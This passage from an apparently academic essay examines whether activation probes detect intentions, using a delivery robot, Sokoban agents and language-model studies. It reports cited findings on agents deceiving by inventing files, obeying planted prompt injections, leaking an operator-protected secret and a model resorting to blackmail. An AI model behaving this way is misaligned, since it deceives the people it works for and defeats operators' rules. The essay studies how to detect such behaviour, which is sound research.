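The third premise is that researchers validate the probe on labels made in the same way, which is a practice they could change. It also assumes that the label is the standard against which the probe should be judged. Cronbach and Meehl question this kind of assumption with the example of a psychologist who treats counting dots in a copying task as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks it against a psychiatrist's rating. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. When asked why, the psychiatrist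 recalls that the patient was rather easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously a better sign of rigidity than counting dots. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that if several such measures agree, they all reflect some common factor, and none has a special claim to be the criterion.

The corridor the robot enters is the same kind of evidence as the blotter. A robot that intends to reach the dock usually enters the corridor leading to it, but it can enter that corridor for other reasons, and sometimes it goes elsewhere before heading to the dock. When the probe and the label disagree, the label may be wrong, so even a probe that read plans perfectly would not always match it.

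### What convergence would require

The remaining premise is that nothing else determines what the probe measures. Whether this is true depends on what else the researchers have done. When no single criterion is good enough, researchers can use what Cronbach and Meehl called construct validation. They ask which relations should and should not hold if the test measures what they think it measures, and then check as many as they can. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers postulate to explain a pattern of results.

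Their anxiety test illustrates the method. The table lists the test's results alongside findings that would support the claim that the robot's probe detects an intention to reach the dock.

| What researchers check | Anxiety test | Probe for "going to the dock" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a measure made in another way | Correlates 0.68 with another anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | Matches the destination on trips where a technician has set it |
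| Differences between groups | Highest average in patients with anxiety states, lowest in psychopathic patients | Higher when the battery is low and no urgent parcel is waiting, before the wheels turn |
| Behaviour in a new situation | Correlates 0.55 with how far painful shocks impair thinking | Stays high while the robot goes round a box |
| Relations that should be absent | Negligible correlation with social class or vocational aim | Does not follow wheel angle or speed when the destination stays the same |

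The last row is as important as the others. The absence of the expected correlations made it fairly safe to reject the idea that the test measured academic ambition. For the probe, the main rival explanation is that it detects a steering command being prepared. If its reading changed whenever the wheels turned to avoid an obstacle, that would be strong evidence for this explanation.

Researchers can also change the agent and check whether the probe's reading and the agent's behavior change as they should. Cronbach and Meehl consider a retest after an experimental change more powerful than one after uncontrolled experiences. They mention the psychologist Stanley Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but no worse on conventional verbal tests. He argued that the maze test was therefore the better measure of "planfulness". An intervention on the robot's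 activations could provide similar evidence if it disrupted the robot's route to the dock but not its ability to avoid walls.

Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when researchers made the measures in different ways. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to the NYU slides, Chang considers the standards of Wedgwood's critics as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and thinks their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Ten probes on ten layers of the robot's network will probably agree too, because they all learned the same corridor labels. It would be stronger evidence if a probe trained on corridors agreed with one trained on whether the robot had radioed ahead to reserve a charger. The two could still share an error, but they would have fewer sources of error in common.

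This method also requires researchers to say in advance what they mean by an intention. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. Similarly, if the probe's reading stays at "store room" while the robot charges at the dock, a follower of Bratman would see a success, while someone who equates the intention with the next turn would see an error. Researchers also have to accept failures, and cannot keep the claim by redefining "intention" each time the expected relations fail to appear.

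*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows what evidence beyond accuracy can add. The researchers gave a language-model agent tasks that it could not properly complete because, for example, a tool was broken or a file was missing. They labelled each run "honest" if the agent eventually reported the problem and "deceptive" if it did something like inventing a file. Their detector used activations from the steps before the first one that revealed the outcome, and it separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.894. When they removed the last seven of those earlier steps, a detector trained on the remaining ones scored 0.904.

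So far the circularity argument applies in full, even though the agent uses language, because the labels came from what the agent eventually did. An early signal might reflect a plan to deceive, or it might reflect a way of working, such as trying one workaround after another, that tends to end in a made-up file. Li and colleagues acknowledge that prediction alone does not establish whether the activations affect behaviour. They therefore shifted the activations of runs the detector had flagged towards the average for honest runs, and 56.0% of the selected deceptive runs became honest.

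That result did not come from the labels in the way the AUROC did, because the labels could have been just as predictable if the shift had changed nothing. The result is good evidence that the activations influence what the agent does, but weaker evidence of an intention to deceive, because the shift may have made the agent more willing to give up on a task or less inclined to guess. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to test for the absence of certain correlations, which Cronbach and Meehl also relied on. For instance, if the shift acts on an intention to deceive, it should not make the agent abandon tasks it can complete.

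### The interpretationist's reply

Interpretationists such as Dennett, who think intentions are patterns in what an agent does, can object that this standard is too demanding. They will argue that if a probe predicts the robot's conduct across enough circumstances, it has detected the robot's intention, because there is no further fact to detect. On their view, the premise that nothing else fixes what the probe measures may be true, but it doesn't show that the probe fails to detect intentions.

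If successful prediction is enough, as it is under this reply, then a baseline probe that predicts equally well from the battery gauge has also detected the intention. Reading the activations would then be worthwhile only where it made the prediction earlier or more accurate, which researchers may not welcome.

The more serious difficulty is with "enough circumstances". A test set usually contains only circumstances that occurred, drawn from the same kind of trips as the training set. The robot always reaches the same fork, with the dock on the left, so "it is going to the dock" and "it is going down the left-hand corridor" lead to identical predictions. A thousand more such trips would not separate them, just as another thousand readings in melting ice and boiling water would not have revealed the difference between mercury and alcohol thermometers, which appeared at temperatures in between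 and had to be measured there.

An interpretationist can accept this without giving up her view. She needs the prediction to hold when the dock is on the right, when the battery is already full and when someone is standing in the way, because the pattern she calls an intention covers those cases too. She can fairly add that nobody tests a thermometer at every temperature, so a reasonable variety of cases should be enough. But she still needs much the same experiments as someone who believes the intention is a distinct state inside the robot. They will disagree about what a success means, and about whether two probes can both be right if their predictions differ only in untested cases.

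On either view, the circularity argument succeeds against a claim based only on accuracy on ordinary held-out trips. It fails once researchers have evidence that the labels did not contain, because its fourth premise is then false. If the dock moves to the right-hand corridor and the probe still outputs "left" as the robot sets off to charge, that result counts against the probe. If the probe's output changes with the dock's location, a prediction about corridors can no longer explain its success.

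## Internal signals that predict an action without being an intention

A probe could predict that the delivery robot will turn left without detecting any intention to reach the dock. It may instead detect the robot's situation, such as a battery at 15%, which usually precedes a trip to the dock. It may detect that the robot has already begun to steer or has a steering command ready. It may detect a habit of turning left at this fork, regardless of what the robot gains. Or it may detect a general tendency, such as caution, that makes the robot favour the emptier corridor at any fork but doesn't determine which way it turns at this one.

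Each explanation needs its own control, because a probe can pass one and fail another.

| What the probe may read | Control | Result that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Give a baseline probe everything an observer could see, or compare trips that start from the same situation and end differently | The baseline does as well, or the probe cannot tell the matched trips apart |
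| A movement under way | Save the activations earlier, and give the baseline the robot's path, speed and wheel angle so far | The score collapses at earlier points, or the baseline catches up |
| A habit | Compare the probe with a constant guess, then make the usual choice pointless | The constant guess does as well, or the robot goes left even with a full battery |
| A general tendency | Try the probe on other forks and tasks, and shift the activations in directions that have nothing to do with the dock | The reading rises wherever the robot is cautious, or unrelated shifts change the turn just as often |

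Any of these results would mean that the probe's score is no longer a reason to believe the robot has an intention, but none would prove that it has no intention. A low battery may be why the robot intends to charge, in which case the gauge and the intention predict the same turn.

### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), a study from the University of Tartu, looked for one agent's destination in another agent's network. Three simulated agents moved around a flat space with three landmarks. Their reward was highest when every landmark had an agent near it and no agents collided, so each had to head for a landmark the others were not heading for. At every step, an agent's network received 14 numbers giving the agent's own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The network passed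 these through two hidden layers to produce an acceleration. The researchers trained the agents with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which uses information about all the agents during training but afterwards has each agent act only on its own observations.

The researchers then recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps and fitted a separate linear probe for each step. They used a future-action label, the landmark that another agent was covering when the episode ended. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 55% to 80% of the time, depending on the step. Probes on the observations, or on the accelerations the network produced, stayed close to 33%. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate than those on the first, and the researchers suggest this is because that layer relates more to the agent's own next action.

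The researchers conclude that the agents represent information about each other's intentions. Their baseline was weak, though. The obvious way to guess where an agent will end up is to find the landmark nearest to it, but the baseline was a linear probe, which, as they point out, cannot calculate distances from coordinates. They also suggest that the first-layer probes may have beaten chance at the first step by assuming that each agent goes to the closest landmark. If so, a short program that picked the nearest landmark might have matched the hidden layer, and the layer would contain a convenient description of the situation. The researchers report no such baseline. Bush and colleagues likewise compared their Sokoban probes with baseline probes that received the raw observation.

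This probe reads one agent's network to predict what another agent will do. Even a perfect score would show at most that the first agent's network contains an estimate of the second agent's destination. The second agent's intention, if it has one, is in its own network. The researchers also probed each agent's network for that agent's own final landmark. These predictions were generally better, as the researchers had expected, because the hidden layers guide the agent's own actions.

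Agents that always trained in the same order developed favourite landmarks. In one run, agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of episodes, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by always predicting landmark 3. This would have raised the probes' scores, so the researchers shuffled the order of the agents in each training episode. The scores above come from agents trained this way. Some favouritism remained, and the researchers attribute the slightly above-chance scores for the observations and accelerations to it.

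The researchers also tested what the agents did when their favourite landmark was taken. They paired a trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, which always went to the same landmarks and left one free. An agent that intends to cover whichever landmark the others leave should go to the free one. The unshuffled agents did well when the free landmark was their favourite and badly when it was their least favourite. On average, they and their partners covered all three landmarks in 31% of episodes with Sheldon partners, compared with 55% with the partners they had trained with. For the shuffled agents, the figures were 40% and 43%.

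So the agent whose destination was easiest to predict adapted badly when its circumstances changed. The full-battery test checks the robot for the same inflexibility. If the robot goes to the dock even with a full battery, a probe that predicted the turn may have detected a habit rather than an intention. Slowly drifting preferences cause a related problem, because activity that merely changes slowly can appear to encode values inferred from an animal's choices.

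### A partner on its way to a corridor

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) studies a similar question in a simpler environment. Two agents start at the bottom of a grid nine squares wide and seven high, and each must pass through one of three corridors to reach its own goal at the top. Each knows its own goal but not its partner's, and they incur a penalty if they collide in a corridor. Cao trained a linear probe to read the partner's target corridor from one agent's activations. The probe's macro F1 was 0.344 at step zero, about chance for three corridors, and 0.903 by step five. Cao took this to mean that the agent was tracking its partner's intent.

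But the agent could also see its partner. After five steps on a grid seven squares high, the partner may already be at the mouth of a corridor or inside it, where any observer could tell which one it was heading for. Cao's post gives no score for a baseline that used only the partner's position, so visible position may explain most or all of the rise. An agent that gradually worked out its partner's goal would produce the same curve, because it would also know nothing about that goal at step zero, before the partner has moved.

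The missing baseline, a model trained to predict the same labels from the partner's path so far, would be easy to run. A good enough baseline given all of the agent's observations should match the probe, so it would be more informative to test whether the agent uses the estimate when it chooses its own route.

Cao tested this by adding the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's activations during an episode, as if the partner were heading there. The probabilities of the agent's next action changed slightly, but its longer route did not. Only the shift towards "right" had a larger effect than a random shift, 1.35 times as large. Cao's explanation is that a probe finds the direction that best predicts the label, while the policy may read the same information from somewhere else in the activations. That may be correct, but it leaves no evidence that the agent relied on what the probe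 found, which was Harding's second requirement for a representation.

Cao also points out that both agents ran on the same network weights, so what looks like an inference about the partner may be an artefact of the shared network. Training the two agents separately would remove this confound.

### Text as the visible situation

A language-model agent's situation is mostly described in the text it has read, so researchers can use a classifier trained on that text as a baseline for the probe. They can also check whether the probe has learned the topic of the text instead of what the model is about to do.

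Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, found that a model's activations identified the domain of a prompt much more reliably than they predicted the model's behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe response and read its activations at the last token, before it continued. They could identify the prompt's domain from these activations with an AUROC of 0.999. Their best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. They also trained probes on one domain and tested them on another, and in five of the six pairings the probes did not transfer usefully. A probe that had detected a decision to behave badly should have kept at least some of its accuracy in a new domain.

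In another test, they found a direction that separated a specially trained version of a Qwen coding model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. This perfect score at telling the models apart did not let the direction warn of unsafe actions. When they tried it as an alarm on 342 examples in which a Qwen model was continuing an unsafe course of action, it never went off.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied assistants that ask unnecessary clarifying questions. The assistant sees a one-line request and a workspace with three items, and must either act on an item or ask a question. Five of the models screened often asked even when the request could mean only one item. Probes on the activations just before the reply predicted with an AUROC of at least 0.997 whether a model would ask. But a baseline reached 0.93 to 0.99 on the Qwen model using only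 the content of the prompt, such as its words, the position of the requested item and the number of distracting items.

The baseline did so well partly because the models used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next word-piece. The same prompt therefore always produces the same reply. Since the prompt determines whether the model asks, a good enough text baseline could in principle match any probe. Zavattari and colleagues therefore treat the near-perfect scores as weak evidence and base their claims on interventions.

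Moving the activations along the probe's learned direction, at the single position just before the reply, turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. Random directions changed at most one case in 74, but those shifts were weaker than the ones that produced the 72% to 100% figures. At the same weaker strength, the probe's direction changed 12% to 20% of cases in four models and 75% in the fifth, still well above the random result.

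The interventions also showed that a probe can read information that the model barely uses. In the Qwen model, the shift changed 97% of decisions at layer 28 but none at layers 12 and 20, and across the models the decision became readable well before a shift could change it. Zavattari and colleagues trained another probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, it correctly indicated "clear" even when the model went on to ask a question. Pushing this reading further towards "clear" removed at most one question in 74 in the Qwen model and none in 76 in gemma, a model from Google. The models' accurate and relevant information about ambiguity therefore had almost no effect on what they did.

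### Runs that start from the same state

A stricter way to rule out the influence of the situation is to hold it fixed. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in text for an agent to read. They returned an agent to the exact point where it first read the injection, then let it continue several times with some randomness in its choice of words. From some of these states, the agent obeyed the attacker in one run and resisted in another. If researchers compare obedient runs only with resistant runs from the same state, a score that depends only on the state is the same for both, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well it identifies dangerous situations.

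An ordinary AUROC hides this because it mixes two kinds of comparison:

AUROC = κ · AUROC(same state) + (1 − κ) · AUROC(different states)

Here κ is the share of pairs in which both runs came from the same state. Suppose κ is 2% and a probe scores 0.95 on the other 98% of pairs. Even if the probe does no better than chance (0.5) at predicting in which of two runs from the same state the agent will obey, its overall score is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

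Contrary to their expectation, Jia and colleagues found that probes on the agent's activations did not detect its decision earlier than text classifiers did. In the first 20% of the agent's written reasoning, the probes scored between 0.07 worse and 0.03 better than a text classifier across five settings.

This control requires an agent that sometimes acts differently from the same state. If the robot's network always gives the same output for the same input, researchers can get different turns only by changing the situation, such as by moving the dock.

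### Warnings that come at the last moment

A probe can predict a language-model agent's action merely because the action is imminent. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), an agent holds a secret that its operator has told it never to share, and another agent asks for it over up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times before giving in. Raghav's probe uses the agent's activations before each reply to predict whether that reply will contain the secret. Raghav compared each reply only with others from the same scenario and round, to keep the probe from benefiting from differences between scenarios or between early and late rounds.

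On new test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. A word-count text classifier trained on the same labelled replies reached 0.96, a difference within the noise. A monitor that read the conversation without this training reached only 0.75. Most of the probe's advantage over the monitor therefore came from training on labelled examples rather than from using activations, which a comparison with the monitor alone would not have shown.

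The signal also faded quickly with distance from the act. On development episodes, with the tested scenario always left out of training, the probe scored 0.96 at predicting whether the reply about to be written would leak, 0.75 for the reply after that, and 0.53 for whether the agent would ever leak. We would expect this pattern from a steering command. The agent may have had no plan to give in until just before it did, or it may have had one that the probe could not find. The 0.96 does not show whether the agent had plans for later replies.

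Raghav then tested whether the probe distinguishes permitted disclosures from forbidden ones. Replaying the saved leaks with the operator's rule changed to permit sharing produced a median score change of 0.00. In new episodes, the probe flagged nearly every disclosure made right after the agent had read the secret, whether or not the rule allowed it. The probe therefore mostly detects a coming disclosure and is a poor guide to whether the agent is about to break a rule. Raghav leaves open whether the probe detects a decision to disclose or the situation that prompts one.

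### Likely behaviour and settled plans

Researchers often train a probe on examples in which the behaviour has already happened and hope that it will also give early warning. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They studied four models that write out their reasoning before answering, and six behaviours, including refusing a request, flattering the user and obeying a planted instruction. After every sentence of a response, they had the model complete the rest ten times, and they labelled the activations at the end of that sentence with the share of completions that showed the behaviour.

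They then compared two linear probes. One was trained only on the final answers, where the behaviour was already present in the text. The other was trained to predict the outcome from every sentence, including the early reasoning. The first predicted the outcome poorly from early reasoning, and the gap between the two narrowed only towards the end. The second was right 64% to 91% of the time about whether the behaviour was more likely than not. A probe that detects a lie already in the text may therefore be of little use for predicting one.

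Kortukov and colleagues describe the signals behind the better probe as, intuitively, capturing the model's intentions. They compared the probe only with a random guess and the dataset average, so they did not test whether the prompt's wording or topic would have predicted the outcome equally well. The label is also a share of endings, which describes how the model tends to behave from that point on. A probe that outputs 0.7 when seven endings in ten go a certain way has measured that tendency correctly, but it has not found a commitment, because the model has not made one. In one of their examples, the model complied 70% of the time when its response opened with "Okay" and 40% of the time when it opened with "Alright". If one word makes that much difference, the model had hardly decided whether to comply before that word.

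The same resampling method could test for something closer to what Bratman means by an intention. If the agent has formed one, the share of resampled continuations that end in the action should move to nearly 0 or nearly 1 well before the answer, and stay there when researchers insert a sentence that raises another option. A probe that tracked this change on prompts where the outcome was open at the start would more plausibly be detecting a commitment than one that predicts the average tendency.

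Kortukov and colleagues also used their predictions to control the models. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and the researchers kept the one for which a probe predicted the highest or lowest chance of the behaviour. In one test, this lowered the rate at which a DeepSeek model chose short-term rewards from 46.2% to 5.1%, or raised it to 88.9%. The method is useful in practice, but it does not intervene on the activations. Any accurate predictor could be used to choose between sentences in this way, so the result does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

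Interventions can reveal a general tendency if they include the right comparisons. Zavattari and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between telling a model to always ask questions and telling it to never ask them. In gemma, at the milder steering strength, this direction turned all 76 unnecessary questions into actions, while the direction learned from the model's own decisions turned only 9. In the Qwen model, the second direction turned 5 of 74 and the learned direction turned 15. The gemma result suggests that the outcome depended more on a broad switch between asking and acting than on a decision about the particular request. Fomin and colleagues made a similar comparison in a scenario where a Gemma model could resort to blackmail. Shifts along directions for emotions looked less specific when compared with shifts along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

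Several of these explanations could apply to the deception study by Li and colleagues, whose detector reached an AUROC of 0.894 before the outcome showed. They state that their labels mark observable behaviour, not latent intent, and that the signals predict outcomes without being direct evidence of an intention to deceive. On average, their detectors scored 0.512 after the first step of a run and 0.800 after ten. They trained these detectors on averages over longer stretches of a run and did not retrain them for a single step, so the low starting score does not prove that the early activations contained no signal. The rise could come from a growing plan to deceive or from a growing record of failed attempts, which is also in the transcript. A classifier trained on the transcript up to the same step would help to separate the two, but they do not report one.

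The steering result is similarly ambiguous. Shifting the activations made 121 of the 216 flagged deceptive runs honest, but the detector had also flagged 48 runs that would have ended honestly without the shift. Under the same shift, 35 of these stayed honest and 13 became deceptive. If the shift had only removed an intention to deceive, it should not have changed the outcome of those 13 runs. It may have disturbed the runs enough to change outcomes either way. Shifting the same runs by an equal amount in random directions would show how many of the 121 changes were due to such disturbance.

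## A Sokoban agent: from predicted moves to evidence of a plan

In their study of a network that plays Sokoban, Bush and colleagues compared their steering with random shifts and tracked the network's activations as it chose its moves. They began with labels taken from the network's future actions, so the circularity argument applies fully to their first results, but it is weaker against some of the later ones.

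Bush and colleagues used a version of Sokoban with an 8 by 8 board, walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent has to get every box onto a target. It can push a box by walking into it but cannot pull one, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent's network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from 2019. It is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. For every square of the board, each layer keeps 32 activations at the corresponding position. Unlike MuZero, the DRC has no built-in game simulator or search procedure, so it must have learned any planning it does during training. After 250 million moves of trial and error, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before.

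### A map of later moves

Bush and colleagues gave each square two labels at every step of an episode. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if that does not happen again. Suppose a box will travel two squares to the right and then one square up. The box's current square gets the push label "right", the next square also gets "right", and the one after that gets "up". Drawn as arrows, these labels trace the box's route. They depend on the agent's later moves, so they can be assigned only after the episode is over.

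The probe for a square receives the 32 activations that one layer keeps for that square. It has 32 weights for each of the five possible labels, or 160 in all, so it has little capacity to work out a route by itself. Its baseline receives only what the board shows on the same square, such as a wall, a box or an empty target. Averaging the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues report for the five labels gives these macro F1 values:

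| What the probe receives | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 activations | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 activations | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 activations | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The square as the board shows it | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The gap is large, but the baseline is very weak. Its input is a single square, which does not show where the nearest box is, and its F1 score was zero for three of the four directions. When the baseline was also given the eight surrounding squares, its macro F1 roughly doubled, to 0.46 for the agent's steps and 0.52 for the pushes. The activation probes gained much less from the same change, which suggests that the network stores most of what it has computed about a square at that square's position.

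Sokoban involves no chance and the trained agent always takes its top-rated action, so a good enough baseline could close the gap, as with the language models that used greedy decoding. The scores therefore show that the network has already computed where boxes will go and stores the result in a form that a probe with 160 weights can read, but not what the network uses the result for.

Another kind of future-action label worked badly. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's actions from one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 weights, but they beat their baseline by only a small margin. The network apparently stores the agent's planned routes but not the timing of each action. So a probe trained on the agent's later actions works well only if its labels match the way the network stores the information.

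### Routes that the agent never took

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the plans influence its actions. To look for signs that the agent forms and evaluates plans, they drew the decoded map after successive ticks. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several could grow during the same tick.

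Some routes also disappeared. On one level, the map after the first tick showed a box going down a corridor to a nearby target. This would have made the level unsolvable, because the box would have blocked the agent's way to the side it needed to push from and to another box further on. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced this one on the map. On another level, the early maps showed two boxes going to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. By the fifth tick, the map showed the other box going elsewhere.

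The agent never carried out these early routes. The labels record the route that each box eventually took, so the scoring treats the early readings as mistakes. They may be, since a probe that had learned only that boxes tend to go down short corridors would have drawn the same first map. But the board and the probe's weights stay the same between the ticks of a single step, so such a probe should keep drawing the same map. When the reading changes within a step, the change must come from the network's computation, and in these examples it led to a route that worked.

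Bush and colleagues present these cases only as illustrations. They give five for each pattern, on levels they designed to make routes easy to see, and do not count how often the network dropped a good route or kept a bad one.

They did test whether the map improves over time, by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 of the decoded map rose over those ticks, both for the agent's steps and for the pushes. The agent may be refining its plan, but this evidence is again circular, because the score measures agreement with what the agent did later. If the probe correctly reads an early plan that the agent later abandons, the score falls. The rise shows that the probe's readings came to match the agent's later actions, which would also happen if the probe were reading some other signal that grows as the move approaches.

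A different test, which doesn't use a probe, avoids this problem. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. If the network searches backward from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer, and it did. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors (two squares), but it needed three when the corridor was 14 squares long.

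The decoded maps fit it. In five examples with the longest corridor, the map after the third tick showed the agent making the fatal push. During the extra steps, a path grew backward from the far end, and once it reached the mouth of the corridor, the map showed the agent pushing the first box out of the way. The agent then solved the level. Without the extra steps, it made the fatal push on all five. So the early map, which counts as an error against the episode that followed, was right about what the agent would have done if it had been obliged to move at once. That is much better evidence for a draft plan than the macro F1, and repeating the comparison on a thousand levels would be straightforward. (Apparent changes of mind in monkeys raise the same question of whether an early reading was wrong or the animal's plan changed.)

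Bush and colleagues also tested the network on boards with boxes and targets but no agent, which it had never seen in training. The probe still decoded routes that joined boxes to targets. Because the network could not act on these boards, there were no later actions to supply labels, and the probe could not have been detecting an action in preparation. But a route that the network works out where it cannot act is hardly a commitment to push anything, just as someone who solves a chess problem in a newspaper does not intend to play the moves. On some of these boards the routes later faded from the map, and Bush and colleagues do not explain why.

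When the researchers added a wall across a route on the map during an episode, a detour appeared over the following steps. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the old one. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching. Bratman expects intentions to have roughly this kind of stability, but the map would look the same if the network had failed to register that the wall was gone.

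### Sending the agent the long way round

For the third part of their definition, Bush and colleagues intervened on the activations. A probe's weights for the label *k* form a list of 32 numbers, *w*ₖ, and adding that list to a square's activations *g* raises the probe's score for the label:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and turned them into 200 by rotation and reflection. Without intervention, the agent takes the short path. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short path. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped on it. In another 200 levels, they did the same with a short and a long route for a box. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used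 the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The standard deviations in brackets, taken over five sets of random vectors, are very large. For the average to be 27.8% with that spread, at least one set must have diverted the agent on well over half of the levels. Disturbing every square of a short path may be enough to keep an agent off it, whatever the disturbance represents. The trained vectors worked consistently. Their result for boxes in layer 3, 80.6% against 4.1%, is hard to explain by disturbance, but the result for boxes in layer 1 is much less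 convincing.

Unlike the probes' scores, these success rates do not measure agreement with the labels, so they are relevant to Harding's requirement that the network use the information. The same is true of Li and colleagues' steering result.

But these results do not yet show that the vectors changed a plan. Each vector might only bias the agent's movements at one place. An agent nudged away from the short path and towards the first square of the long one may then have to continue along it. One of Bush and colleagues' additional tests gives this objection some support. When they left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction vectors, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's path than for the boxes. Steering the agent seems to have worked largely by closing off squares.

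They reply by pointing to the rest of the map. After four steps with the intervention, the probe decoded a continuous path along the long way, including arrows on squares they had not touched, which a local push would not explain. But by the fourth step the agent may already have been on the long path, and a network that worked out its route afresh from there would produce the same arrows. A map decoded after the intervention but before the first move would settle which explanation is right, and the standing-still procedure could provide one.

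A further experiment answers the objection better. It used 200 blocked-corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. In one version, the researchers added a single direction vector on the target at the mouth of the corridor, representing the agent walking into the corridor there, and did nothing to the box beside that target. To solve the level, the agent had to respond by pushing the box out of the way, a move that the vector does not specify. This intervention was highly successful in layer 2, where a vector on the box's own square, indicating the push directly, did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the vector on the box's square worked much better than the one on the target. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in or just after layer 2.

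So marking a later step changed an earlier one. A bias towards a movement should affect the agent's behaviour only where and when it makes that movement, whereas a plan has to make the earlier steps fit the later ones. Bratman says intentions play a similar role by ruling out options that conflict with them.

### Harder levels and a weaker effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another network of the same design and objected that Bush and colleagues had intervened only on "toy levels". They used difficult levels from a standard collection. Their definition of a causally represented plan has two parts: a simple probe can read the agent's future actions from its activations, and changing the activations changes those actions in the way the probe predicts. Their intervention makes the smallest change to the activations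 *h* that brings the probe's score for a chosen direction up to a level α:

*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖²

Here *p* is the probe's list of weights for that direction. If the score is already high enough, nothing changes.

The probe for box movements had an F1 score of 0.86 and could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing its reading redirected the box 49% of the time on average. This rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.72, but changing its reading redirected the agent only 7% of the time on average, or 21% when success in any direction counted.

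This is compatible with the 90% to 99% that Bush and colleagues obtained. They used levels with a second path that was nearly as good, and they changed many squares at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues instead changed one square in the middle of ordinary play, where the alternative was often bad.

Two findings bear on whether the vectors merely bias the agent's moves. Intervening with the box probe's vector seemed to redirect a box only when this would not obviously trap it, for instance against a wall that it would later need to leave. A plain bias towards "left" would not explain that exception. And when the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually found a better route and took it, so it was not committed to the imposed route for its own sake. The researchers give a less flattering explanation for both findings, that they had changed the activations for only one square and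 those for the other squares still contradicted the change.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles start within the first five steps. When a circle began, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.68 at matched moments when the agent was not circling. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent appears to circle to gain time to compute. Future-action labels record only the direction of each step, so a probe trained on them is taught to predict the circling like any other movement.

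Neither study establishes exactly how the network chooses a route. Bush and colleagues compare its method to a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that it scores complete plans against each other and found none, though they report low confidence in this negative result.

### Reading the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), examined the channels inside the same network. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that many stand for a direction. If the "down" channel for boxes is high at a square, a box that reaches that square will go down. They classed 59 channels as path channels and the other 37 as representing something else, such as the locations of targets.

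They tested this classification by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

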